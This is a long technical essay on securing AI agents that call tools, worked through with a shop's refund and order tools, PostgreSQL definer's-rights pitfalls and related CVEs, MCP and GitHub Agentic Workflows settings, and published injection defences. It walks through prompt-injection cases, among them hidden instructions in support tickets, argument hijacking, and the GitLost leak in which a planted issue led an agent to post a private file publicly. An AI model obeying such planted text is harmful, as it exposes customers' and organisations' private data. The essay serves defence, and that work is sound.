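The shop could use lists for its most common cases. A model without tools could read each delivery note and return "leave with a neighbour", "leave in a safe place", "call first" or "other", and staff could read the notes marked "other". If a tenth of the 1,000 daily conversations included a note marked "other", staff would have 100 to read each day. If that is too many, the shop could look through them for common requests and add those to the list.

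The shop could split `send_message` in the same way. For routine news, the agent would choose a prepared message, and the procedure would fill in the order number and date. A hijacked agent couldn't use those messages to plant instructions for another model. Unusual questions would still need free-text replies, and customers' own messages would be free text whatever the shop did.

For text like this, David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: a model that reads someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that only summarises customers' messages needs no tools. Without them, an instruction hidden in a message could do little more than spoil the summary, unless another agent acts on it.

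## Deciding who chooses the record a procedure acts on

A customer signs in to the shop's website, opens a chat and gets the agent to call `get_order(48211)`. The procedure passes the number to a fixed query as a bound parameter. But the order belongs to someone else, so the procedure returns a stranger's address and purchases. Checks against injection don't help, because 48211 is a valid order number. The shop has to decide who may choose the target, meaning the record, account or repository a procedure acts on.

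### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy (1988) named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*. He tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and they could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. A file called STAT, in the same directory, held the compiler's record of which language features people used. Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX so that it could write to STAT.

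The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX either, because someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever anyone added another.

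The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler got the licence. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. A developer can cause the same problem by switching an old procedure from invoker's rights to definer's rights.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence. It needed the licence only for the statistics, but it was a confused deputy because it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority a request relied on. The shop's `refund_order` is in the same position when it runs with definer's rights, because the caller names the order and the procedure updates it with its owner's authority, which covers every order.

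Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before it opened a file. A request for BILL under the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### Joining the name to the permission

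Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the destination file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so the compiler would need no rules about which names to refuse.

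Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that access lists can't provide it. An access list is stored with a file and lists who may use it. Programs therefore need a separate way to refer to the file, usually its name, which anyone can type whether or not they may use the file.

Miller and colleagues also answer the common objection that nobody can take a capability back. To lend Bob access to something, Alice can give him a capability for a forwarder that passes his requests on to it. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer does anything.

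A language model can't hold a capability in quite this sense, because it can write any text, including the name of something it has no right to use. The shop's server can hold the capabilities instead. When a conversation starts, the server looks up the customer's open orders, labels them `order_A` and `order_B`, and stores them in a list for that conversation. The tools accept only those labels. If the model writes `order_C`, the server finds nothing. If an attacker copies `order_A` into a different conversation, the server looks it up in that conversation's own list. Deleting the list when the conversation ends revokes access.

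This takes some extra work. Customers quote order numbers, so the server has to show the model which number belongs to which label. Handling a business customer with 300 open orders would also require a search tool limited to those orders.

### From 50,000 reachable orders to two

The shop can get the same limit without labels. It keeps the order number as a parameter and has the procedure check who owns the order:

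```sql
SELECT total, refunded INTO paid, already_refunded
  FROM orders
 WHERE order_id = requested_order
   AND customer_id = signed_in_customer
   FOR UPDATE;

IF NOT FOUND THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'order not found';
END IF;
```

The model supplies `requested_order` and the server supplies `signed_in_customer`. The error is the same whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so a caller can't use it to find out which order numbers are real.

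The table shows how many refundable orders a hijacked agent could reach in one conversation, assuming $60 per order and two refundable orders per customer.

| How the shop sets the target | Orders within reach | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplies any order number | 50,000 | $3,000,000 |
| The model supplies the number of any order scanned as returned | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| The login determines the customer, and the model picks one of their orders | 2 | $120 |
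| The customer opens the chat from an order's page, and the server takes the order from there | 1 | $60 |

The shop can require both that the customer owns the order and that the warehouse has scanned it as returned. Only 2% of the refundable orders have been scanned as returned, so a customer with two orders would have 0.04 returned orders on average, worth $2.40. The real figure would be higher, because people who ask about refunds are more likely than most to have returned something.

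The ownership check also makes a large attack much slower. A single hijacked conversation can reach every order without the check, but with it an attacker would need to hijack conversations with 25,000 different customers, which is the shop's entire traffic for 25 days.

All three procedures need the check. If `send_message` could write only to the signed-in customer but `get_order` still accepted any order, an attacker could sign in under their own name, have the agent look up strangers' orders, and read the details in its replies.

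The check has to run in the procedure, or in the server in front of it, after the model has written its request. If `customer_id` is an ordinary tool parameter, the model still chooses the customer, even when the prompt contains the right value.

Chats with people who haven't signed in are harder to handle. Conventional software should verify the person's identity, for example by sending a code to the email address on the order, and then set which customer the procedure acts on. If the agent does the checking instead, say by asking for a name and postcode, it could accept wrong answers when it has been hijacked or deceived.

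### Filling in the customer from the login

Google's MCP Toolbox supports this with authenticated parameters. The developer links a parameter to one field of the ID token (a signed statement of who the user is) issued by a specified sign-in service. The application sends the token in each request's header. According to Google, the Toolbox fills the parameter from the token and doesn't accept a value for it in the request body, where ordinary parameters go. A model that writes only the ordinary parameters can therefore call the tool but can't choose whose records it returns.

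The shop's `get_order` could look like this:

```yaml
kind: tools
name: get_order
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-db
description: Look up one of the customer's orders.
statement: |
  SELECT order_id, status, total FROM orders
  WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2
parameters:
  - name: order_id
    type: integer
    description: The order number
  - name: customer_id
    type: string
    description: Filled in from the customer's login
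    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: sub
```

Here `sub` is the token field that holds the user's ID. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows an application filling in a tenant ID the same way. A software company that kept many shops' orders in one database would also need this to keep one shop's staff out of another's records.

The Toolbox also has a setting called `authRequired`, which a developer could easily mistake for this protection. It makes the Toolbox reject calls from users who haven't signed in, but it has no effect on which rows a tool returns. Google's example runs `SELECT * FROM flights`, so every signed-in user would get every flight. If the shop relied on that setting alone, anyone with an account could reach all 50,000 orders.

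A check in the server also has to cover every route into the server. Miggo's *CVE-2026-11719* describes a flaw in the Toolbox's support for different versions of MCP. The code for the newest version checked whether a caller's token permitted a particular tool, but the code for three older versions didn't, so a caller with a read-only token could run administrative tools through an older version. The flaw didn't involve authenticated parameters, but a developer who writes a separate ownership check for each route can make the same mistake. Putting the check inside the stored procedure avoids this, because every route ends there.

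The procedure still relies on the server to pass it the right customer number. If the server instead forwards the user's identity to the database, as Oracle's tools can, stored code can read that identity from the session and use it to control access. A bug that put the wrong customer number into a parameter would then do no harm. This probably suits staff better than a shop's customers, because someone has to set up database users for the people who sign in.

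### Taking the target from the event

A login doesn't determine which record to act on when the user has permission to act on many. A support worker can refund any customer, and an agent that sorts a project's issues may need to comment on any of them. In these cases, the event that started the work can often determine the record.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which an agent requests writes and a separate job carries them out, follow this approach. For comments, the workflow's author controls the target with one setting:

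| Setting | Where the comment goes |
|---|---|
| None, or `triggering` | The issue, pull request or discussion that started the workflow |
| A number | The item with that number |
| `*` | The item the agent names |

Unless the author chose `*`, the write job ignores any number the agent supplies. GitHub doesn't allow prompt instructions or the tool's schema to replace this check, and requires tests that confirm each setting works when the job runs. If a stranger opens an issue containing hidden instructions to post on other issues, the agent's comment still goes on the stranger's issue.

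Ignoring the agent's number is fine for comments but dangerous for refunds. Suppose a customer opens the chat from one order's page and then asks for a refund on their other order. If the software silently replaced the agent's order number with the one from the page, it would refund the wrong order. `refund_order` should refuse the call when the two numbers differ.

An author who chooses `*` can still limit the agent's choice. The agent may edit an existing comment only if the author has listed that comment's ID, and may write to another repository only if the author has listed that repository's exact name. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes the same settings for pushing code to a pull request's branch, with further checks on the pull request's title and labels. Labels are the better check, because whoever opens a pull request writes its title.

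The integrations with other companies' issue trackers are less consistent. The author fixes in advance which Linear issue the agent may comment on or update, but the agent supplies the key of the Jira issue it writes to. The only settings that GitHub lists for every Jira write are a maximum number of writes and a preview mode, so the Jira account's permissions appear to be the main limit on which issues a hijacked agent could change. An author should give that account access to as few projects as possible.

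### Checking where an argument came from

Sometimes the model has to find the target in something it reads. A support worker might ask the staff agent to refund the order mentioned in ticket 812. The worker's login permits refunds on any order, and no event has supplied an order number. Software can still check where the agent got the number.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) studies attacks that such a check might stop. In what the paper calls within-tool hijacking, the attacker uses only tools the user's task already needs and changes a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, a file path or a permission. A list of permitted tools can't prevent this, because the agent calls the right tool.

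They looked for within-tool hijacking in AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software with an attacker's goals. Of its 629 pairs, 85 involved within-tool hijacking, 524 needed an extra tool and 20 were unclear. Within-tool hijacking made up 42 of the 144 banking pairs but only 18 of the 240 office pairs, so it is probably a bigger concern for agents that move money.

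ToolFence works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one names a tool and usually how many times the agent may use it. For every sensitive argument, it gives either an exact value or the tool output that the value must come from.
2. The agent works as usual and proposes calls.
3. Conventional software compares each call with the permissions and blocks it if a sensitive argument doesn't match.
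4. If the agent needs a permission that the list doesn't include, another model decides whether to grant it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a planted message gives a different account. If the agent tries to pay that account, ToolFence blocks the payment because the account number didn't come from the bill, even though the tool and the amount are right. It also blocks a second payment to the correct recipient, because the permission covers only one payment.

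With the model Qwen3-max, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. Adding ToolFence lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 66.3% to 64.3% when there was no attack, but raised it from 55.2% to 62.1% under attack. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, a stricter design that runs the agent's plan in a custom interpreter, took 81.7 seconds.

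The argument checks account for much of the protection. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% in an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, but barely changed the number of tasks the agent completed.

ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over many records that the agent reads during a long task. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Planted records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, so the model that reviews new permissions may approve it. All these tests used attacks from existing collections, so an attacker who studied ToolFence might do better, even on AgentDojo.

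In a separate test, ToolFence's strictest settings let through 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number came from the user, so checking its origin couldn't catch the fraud.

This weakness matters a great deal for the shop's customer-facing agent, because ToolFence treats the user's request as trustworthy and the user is a customer who may be the attacker. If a thief enters a stranger's order number, ToolFence accepts it because it came from the user's request. The shop still needs the ownership check for customers, and should keep origin checks for agents that work for its staff.

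### Labelling the sources correctly

A check on origin depends on accurate labels. ToolFence assigns many of its labels by matching text. If an account number appears word for word in the user's request, its label is "user". If the agent copied it from a tool's output, the label names that tool. Otherwise the label is "model", which counts against the call. The method also depends on someone marking the right arguments as sensitive, because ToolFence doesn't restrict the others.

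*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. It takes permissions only from the user's request, freezes each call's arguments before the call runs, and looks them up in a record of values the agent has already encountered. The people who deploy the system assign each value a label for its origin. If they label a public web form as trusted, PACE will treat whatever strangers type into it as trusted.

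PACE can also lose track of a value when the model translates, paraphrases or joins pieces of text, because the result may no longer match anything in the record. The software also can't detect hidden effects inside a tool, such as a second call the tool makes by itself.

For each call, PACE checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects and whether untrusted or secret data could flow into a harmful effect. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, each check alone reduced successful attacks to zero. But the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks with just the data-flow check, compared with 64.6% with just the authorisation check and 76.8% with no defence. Ordinary tasks also depend on outside data, so a system that blocks every risky action influenced by such data prevents most useful work.

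The full system combines the checks and can restore a call that the data-flow check blocked if the user's request authorises it. Restoring these calls makes the system much more useful, but the paper's proofs about data flow apply to a stricter version that the researchers didn't test. In a small trial with attacks adapted to the defence, 21 of 30 succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

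*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the context of a call and pick from a small fixed set of labels that record, for example, whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then allow or block the call based on those labels. Before deployment, people review the rules, and a solver program searches every possible combination of labels for one in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement.

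The solver can show that the rules are consistent with the safety requirements, but not that the model will label a particular argument correctly. If the model labels an account number from a planted email as the user's own, the rules may allow the payment. A model can recognize paraphrases that text matching misses, but it can also make mistakes that text matching wouldn't, and an attacker may be able to cause them.

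| System | What it relies on to label sources | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, with Qwen3-max | Text matching and a correct list of sensitive arguments | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| PACE, with Qwen-3.8-27B | Value matching and labels from the people who deploy it | 48.0% → 0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
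| ActGov, with Qwen3.6-flash | A language model's judgement | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and attacks. The attack rates for PACE are for the most successful group of attacks, while those for ToolFence are averages over six kinds of attack. PACE also did worse with other models. With one of OpenAI's, it reduced the rate from 100% to 8.1%.

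ActGov's rules also transferred badly to new work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, an agent completed 60% of its tasks under rules developed for that benchmark but only 10% under rules developed for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but the agent completed too few tasks to be of much use. A company that regularly gives its agents new tools would have to keep revising such rules.

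The shop can make labelling easier by storing targets in separate fields. Ticket 812 might have a message that the customer typed and an order field that the shop's software filled in when the customer opened the ticket from an order's page. If a permission accepts only the order field, it rejects a stranger's order number typed in the message, which would pass if the permission accepted any number in the ticket. `refund_order` can also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, which doesn't require labels.

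## Protecting the procedure's definition and the names it uses

Suppose a colleague has reviewed `refund_order`, including its check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. The review stays valid only if callers can't change the procedure's text or what the names in that text refer to. The procedure reads a table called `orders`. If a caller could make that name refer to a different table, the reviewed code would run unchanged but approve refunds based on made-up data.

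### How PostgreSQL looks up a name

Two schemas in a PostgreSQL database can each contain a table called `orders`. A developer can specify one of them with a qualified name, such as `shop.orders`. If the code has only `orders`, PostgreSQL looks first among the session's temporary tables, then through a list of schemas called the search path, and uses the first match. By default, the list holds the schema named after the current user, if there is one, and then a shared schema called `public`.

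Callers can change the search path because it is a session setting, so a definer's-rights function may run with its owner's privileges while looking up tables on a path the caller chose. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* warns that malicious users can create tables, functions or operators that mask the intended ones. Normally any user can create temporary tables, so an attacker may not need unusual permissions. A planted table gives the procedure false data, such as a payment the customer never made. A planted function is worse, because its code runs with the owner's privileges.

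The shop's agent can't create objects or change settings through its three tools. The procedure should still be safe from such changes, because staff and other programs may use the same database, and a flaw in the agent's server could let other SQL through.

### CVE-2018-1058 and the `public` schema

This class of flaw is old. Cybersecurity Help's *Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls in PostgreSQL* (2018) describes one with a 2007 catalogue number. It let users who could call a definer's-rights function gain the privileges of the function's owner.

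CVE-2018-1058 let one PostgreSQL user plant code that ran in another user's ordinary queries. PostgreSQL Wiki's *A Guide to CVE-2018-1058* explains that, by default, anyone who could connect to a database could create objects in the `public` schema, which was on everyone's search path. PostgreSQL searches its built-in functions first, but a planted function could still replace a built-in one if its parameter types fit the call better. If a superuser ran the query, the planted code ran with superuser privileges. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2018-1058* (2018) scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists the backup program `pg_dump` among the affected applications.

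The update of 1 March 2018 consisted mostly of documentation, because administrators could already prevent the attack. According to PostgreSQL, it is enough either to revoke everyone's permission to create objects in `public` or to have applications clear the search path and use qualified names. Revoking the permission is safer where some users can manage roles, since those users can also change other people's search paths. However, it can break applications that create their own tables in `public`. It also doesn't remove anything already planted there, so the wiki recommends checking `public` for functions with names similar to built-in ones.

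PostgreSQL's *Release 15* (2022) made the safer permission the default for new databases, but upgraded and restored databases keep their old permissions. If the shop created its database in 2019 and has upgraded it since, every user may still be able to create objects in `public`.

This still mattered in 2026, when *CVE-2026-2360*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), described a flaw in the PostgreSQL Anonymizer extension that let a user become a superuser by planting an operator in `public`. The risk was higher on PostgreSQL 14 and on databases upgraded from that version or earlier.

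### Writing a definer's-rights function safely

The main repair is one line in the function's definition. If the shop keeps its tables in a schema called `shop`, `refund_order` would begin like this:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION shop.refund_order(requested_order integer,
                                  amount numeric)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$ ... $$;
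```

PostgreSQL sets this path when the function starts and restores the caller's path when it ends. `pg_temp` stands for the session's temporary schema. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because PostgreSQL would then search that schema first. Untrusted users also mustn't be able to create objects in `shop`. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Security*, the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects.

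The developer should also qualify table names in the body, as in `shop.orders`, but still needs the fixed path to protect operators such as `=` and `+`. PostgreSQL looks those up by name too, and hardly anyone qualifies them. As with any new function, the developer also has to revoke everyone's default permission to execute it.

PostgreSQL has a form of function definition that parses the body when the developer creates the function instead of each time it runs. This fixes what the names in the body refer to, so a table that someone plants later under the same name can't redirect the function. The form works only for functions written in plain SQL, so it would suit `get_order` but not `refund_order`, which needs conditions and error messages.

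Later edits can undo this work. Only the owner, or a member of the owning role, can replace a function, so the agent's login must not belong to `refund_owner`. But a trusted developer can make any of these mistakes:

- **Leaving out a setting.** Replacing a function keeps its permissions but resets its other properties to whatever the new command specifies or implies. If the developer forgets `SECURITY DEFINER`, refunds fail and somebody notices. If the developer forgets the search path, refunds keep working and the protection is gone.
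- **Changing a parameter's type.** PostgreSQL treats the result as a new function with the same name. The old version stays in the database, still executable by the agent's login, even if the developer made the change to repair a flaw.
- **Dropping and recreating the function.** The new function starts with the default permissions, so everyone can execute it until the developer revokes that right again.

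A test that reads the live definitions from the database after every release would catch all three. Reading only the latest source file could miss the old version.

PostgreSQL's own developers have missed cases too. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14673* (2026) describes a flaw in `amcheck`, an optional module that checks tables and indexes for damage. The module could run an index's code with the table owner's privileges while using the caller's search path. The flaw's severity score was only 3.8 because, by default, only superusers can call the module. The fix made the module restrict the search path before running the code. The advisory lists 18.5 as the fixed version, but PostgreSQL never released it, so administrators of version 18 need 18.6.

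A function that follows all the rules can still fail because of a flaw in the database itself. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2023-2454* (2023) describes how one form of the command for creating schemas defeated protective changes to the search path. This let an attacker with permission to create schemas run any code as the database's most powerful user.

### When a tool changes after approval

An agent also finds its tools by name, from a list that an MCP server supplies. Whoever runs the server can later change what a name stands for. They might rewrite the tool's description, which the model reads and may follow as an instruction, or leave the description alone and change the code. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

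Security people call this a "rug pull". Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions, storing the approved version and detecting any later change. Once a company has more than a handful of servers, Dhamsania favours doing this in a gateway in front of all of them, because checks inside each server depend on its developer.

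Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition, which also declares the permissions the tool needs. The agent's software can then check who issued the definition and whether anyone has altered it, and can ask for approval again when the version changes. But a dishonest provider can still sign a harmful version, and any provider can change the tool's code without changing the definition. Other software still has to enforce the declared permissions.

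Zhou and Zhang propose going further with effect contracts. A contract lists the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive the data and what the tool may change elsewhere. Software compares the contract with the user's policy before allowing a call. In the containment condition *R* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *A*, with the contract as *B* and the policy as *A*, this checks only *B* ⊆ *A*. It can't establish *R* ⊆ *B*, which requires the contract to list everything the tool really does. The check may allow something the policy forbids if the contract omits an effect, or block permitted work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce.

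Isolation can enforce part of a tool's contract. If the contract names one outside recipient and a firewall blocks every other connection, the tool can't send data anywhere else directly. This works for tools the company runs itself. The company can't confine a tool that runs on a supplier's machines, so it should send that tool as little data as possible. If the shop used a courier's MCP server to track parcels, it could send the tracking number and withhold the customer's name and order history. The courier could still change the tool's code at any time, but it would gain little by doing so.

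GitHub instead uses a hash to protect the configuration behind its tools. When the compiler builds an agentic workflow, it computes a short fingerprint of the author's settings that changes if anyone edits them, and the system checks this hash before the workflow runs. The check is meant to catch someone who, after compilation, raises the limit on new issues from one to unlimited or deletes the list of permitted web domains. It doesn't help if an attacker can change the source and recompile it, because the new hash will match. GitHub therefore also recommends code review, signed commits and rules that protect important branches.

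| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | Any change to the tool's description or parameters | New code behind the same definition |
| Signed definition (ETDI) | A forged or altered definition | A harmful version that the provider signs, and new code behind the same definition |
| Effect contract | A declared effect that the policy forbids | An effect that the contract omits |
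| Hash of the configuration | Edits after compilation | Edits to the source before compilation |

For the shop's own three tools, the most useful measure is probably for the shop to run the server itself and require a second person to approve each deployment, since nobody can then change the tools without deploying new code. The other methods matter more for tools that somebody else maintains.

### Who may add a tool

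A caller who can add procedures doesn't need to tamper with the existing ones. PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026) fixed a flaw of this kind that let an account used for replication, which copies changes to other systems, choose any loadable library on the server to process the data. PostgreSQL now accepts only libraries on an administrator's list, which by default contains only the two that come with it.

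An agent's list of tools is often stored in a configuration file. A coding agent can usually edit the files in its project, and the tool configuration may be one of them. If the agent can add an entry to that file and the software loads it, the set of tools is no longer predefined. The reviewer's bound then has to include anything that a tool registered by the agent could do, which may be everything the computer's user account can do.

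The remedy is to keep the configuration where the agent can't edit it, load it only at the start of a session, and have a person approve changes. Clark and Wilson's rule that only a security officer may change authorisations applies directly. The agent can still suggest a new tool. On GitHub, for example, an agent with permission to open pull requests could propose an edit to its own workflow. This is harmless if a person has to read and merge the edit, but not if the agent can merge it automatically.

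GitHub's software consults the compiler's record of repository copies before it searches the agent's working folder. The agent can't edit this record, so the record serves the same purpose as a fixed search path.

### Fixed tool sets and dynamic discovery

Some builders, for good reason, let an agent look for new tools while it works. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it starts, and that it may learn which tool it needs only after seeing some results. An agent investigating a failed delivery might discover halfway through that a different courier has the parcel. With dynamic discovery, it could find that courier's tracking tool and finish, rather than having to stop because the tool wasn't in a fixed set.

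A fixed set can also preserve flaws. PostgreSQL 18.6 repaired more than two dozen catalogued security flaws, and a company that froze its database at an earlier release would keep them all. A pinned MCP server would also miss later security fixes. A reviewed set therefore needs a quick way to approve updates, or staff will be tempted to bypass the review.

A fixed set lets a reviewer work out the bound before the agent runs. Each new tool adds effects to the bound, and each new server adds text that may carry instructions. Dhamsania reports that Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, measured a 78.3% attack success rate with five MCP servers connected to one agent. Without a rate for a single server, the figure doesn't show how much the extra servers contributed. They could plausibly raise the rate, because instructions in one server's output can affect the agent's calls to all the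 others.

The more tools an agent can use, the more likely it also is that one of them will change for the worse. Suppose each tool had an independent 1% chance per year of a harmful change that nobody caught. The chance of at least one such change in a year would be about 3% for an agent with three tools and about 87% for an agent that could discover 200.

Builders can combine the two approaches by letting agents search only a catalogue of reviewed tools. An agent can then use any tool in the catalogue, unless its session's role limits which ones it can load. Zhou and Zhang suggest a similar staged approach to permissions, in which the agent first explores with limited access, then looks for a plan that fits the permissions it has, and asks for more only if it finds none.

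The shop's customer-facing agent has little need for discovery, since customers mostly ask about orders, refunds and deliveries. For other requests, the shop could copy the `missing_tool` output, which GitHub's specification requires even in a partial implementation. The agent could then report a missing tool to the people who maintain the list.

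## Controlling what procedures return and where it can go

Even a fixed, well-protected set of tools can leak data, because limiting what an agent can change does little to limit what it can disclose. Suppose a thief opens a support ticket and hides an instruction in it. The shop's staff agent, running with a support worker's login, reads the ticket, calls `get_order` on another customer's order, and sends that customer's address to the thief with `send_message`. The agent hasn't changed an order or moved any money. Every permission check passes because the worker is allowed to look up any order and message any customer.

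Whatever a procedure returns enters the model's context (the text the model works from) and usually stays there for the rest of the session. It can influence later calls, and the agent can pass it on through any permitted output. A reviewer therefore has to consider each procedure that returns data together with each one that sends data somewhere.

The easiest remedy is to have procedures return less data. The worker can see the customer's address on their own screen, so `get_order` could give the agent only the order's status, total and delivery day. The shop can also start a new session for each ticket. If the agent handled 40 tickets in one session, an instruction in the last ticket could make it reveal details from the other 39 without looking anything up.

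### What errors and refusals disclose

Error messages also return information to the agent. If a procedure tries to save an email address that another account already uses, PostgreSQL's usual error includes the column name and the address. The caller learns that the address belongs to a customer, and a little about how the shop stores its data. The procedure should catch such errors, return a short code, and write the details to a log that the agent can't read.

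Yes-or-no answers can also reveal an exact value over repeated calls. Suppose a reporting procedure returns only whether an order's total exceeds a given amount. A total below $100 has 10,000 possible values in cents, so a caller who halves the range each time can find it in 14 calls.

### The confinement problem

Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem limits the data a borrowed program can reach. Butler Lampson had already asked what such a program might do with the data it needs for its job in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner.

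A program that handles private data might leak it by writing it to a file that the program's owner can read, or by sending a message. If the system prevents both, the program could still encode some of the data in the bill for its services. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the program has a proper reason to produce it. He called a channel covert if nobody meant it to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. A program that can't communicate with anything is easy to confine, but few useful programs can work that way.

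GitHub excludes covert channels from the attacks that its Agentic Workflows are meant to stop. That seems reasonable for now, because an agent that can post a comment can leak data in it and doesn't need a covert channel.

Narrowing a legitimate channel greatly slows leaks through it but doesn't stop them. If the shop's agent could only choose among eight prepared messages, each choice would carry at most 3 bits. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so the agent would need 18 messages to pass one to an accomplice who knew the code, compared with one message in free text.

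### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security showed how a permitted comment could disclose a private file. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which the agent only requests writes and a separate job carries them out. The workflow that Noma tested:

- started when somebody assigned an issue;
- gave the agent the issue's title and body;
- let the agent reply with a comment;
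- let the agent read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file (a project's introductory document) from a public repository and from a private one, then posted both in a public comment. The model refused some versions of the request, but the researchers found a wording that it followed. The test used Noma's own repositories, so no other organisation lost data.

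The limits on writing didn't prevent this. The agent had no direct write permission, but the write job posted a comment of a kind the author had allowed. By default, GitHub sends a comment to the issue that started the workflow. This protects other people's issues, but the attacker had opened that issue and wanted the data to appear there.

In an interview for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi blames the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *GitHub MCP Exploited* discusses a May 2025 demonstration of the same combination, in which a user asked an agent to look at a public repository's issues and the agent opened a pull request that exposed the names of the user's private repositories. Willison pointed out that GitHub's MCP server provided all three in one package, and said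 he didn't know the best fix.

In March 2026, GitHub also warned that a hijacked agent could leak secrets by encoding them in public issues, pull requests and comments.

### A product flaw or a badly configured workflow

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. An outsider with no access to the organisation could obtain a private file just by opening an issue. Levi says GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this.

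Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead puts much of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. GitHub's documentation supports this reading. By default, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones. Somebody has to supply an additional credential before the agent can read other private repositories.

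But the product made that mistake easy to commit and hard to notice. Once someone supplies the credential, the setting for permitted repositories defaults to everything the credential can read. GitHub also automatically uses a secret with a particular name, even if the workflow file doesn't mention it, so a reviewer who read only that file could miss the wider access.

Another default should have made the attack harder. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes a release of 17 March that made workflows in public repositories show agents only "approved" content unless the workflow's author chose otherwise. Approved content normally comes from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, so the filter should exclude a stranger's issue. Noma used its own repositories, however, and may have written the issue from an owner's account, which the filter would have let through. Its demonstration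 therefore doesn't show whether the filter would have stopped a real outsider.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub hadn't answered The Register's questions or added the warning Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but hadn't issued a security advisory or public statement.

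GitHub's software now addresses the problem more directly. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration*, a workflow running in a public repository can by default read only public repositories, even if its credential permits more. Once an agent has read private data, the gateway also stops it from writing to a public repository. On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged a setting that lets workflow authors turn these protections off.

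The workflow was misconfigured, but the product could detect the dangerous combination, since it had access to which repositories were private and where the comment would appear. A check like that belongs in the product because thousands of workflow authors won't all remember to make it.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Agents also publish private material even when nobody has planted an instruction. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had made public on GitHub. Glow's *PixelLeak* explains that the developers had asked coding agents to summarise their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images included billing records.

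A check on where data may go could have helped, but only if the software had a record that the screenshots were private. A filter for untrusted text wouldn't have helped, because the request came from the developer.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A builder can reduce the influence of untrusted results by having the model decide what to do before it reads them. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its sequence of calls after reading only the user's request, and software then enforces that sequence.

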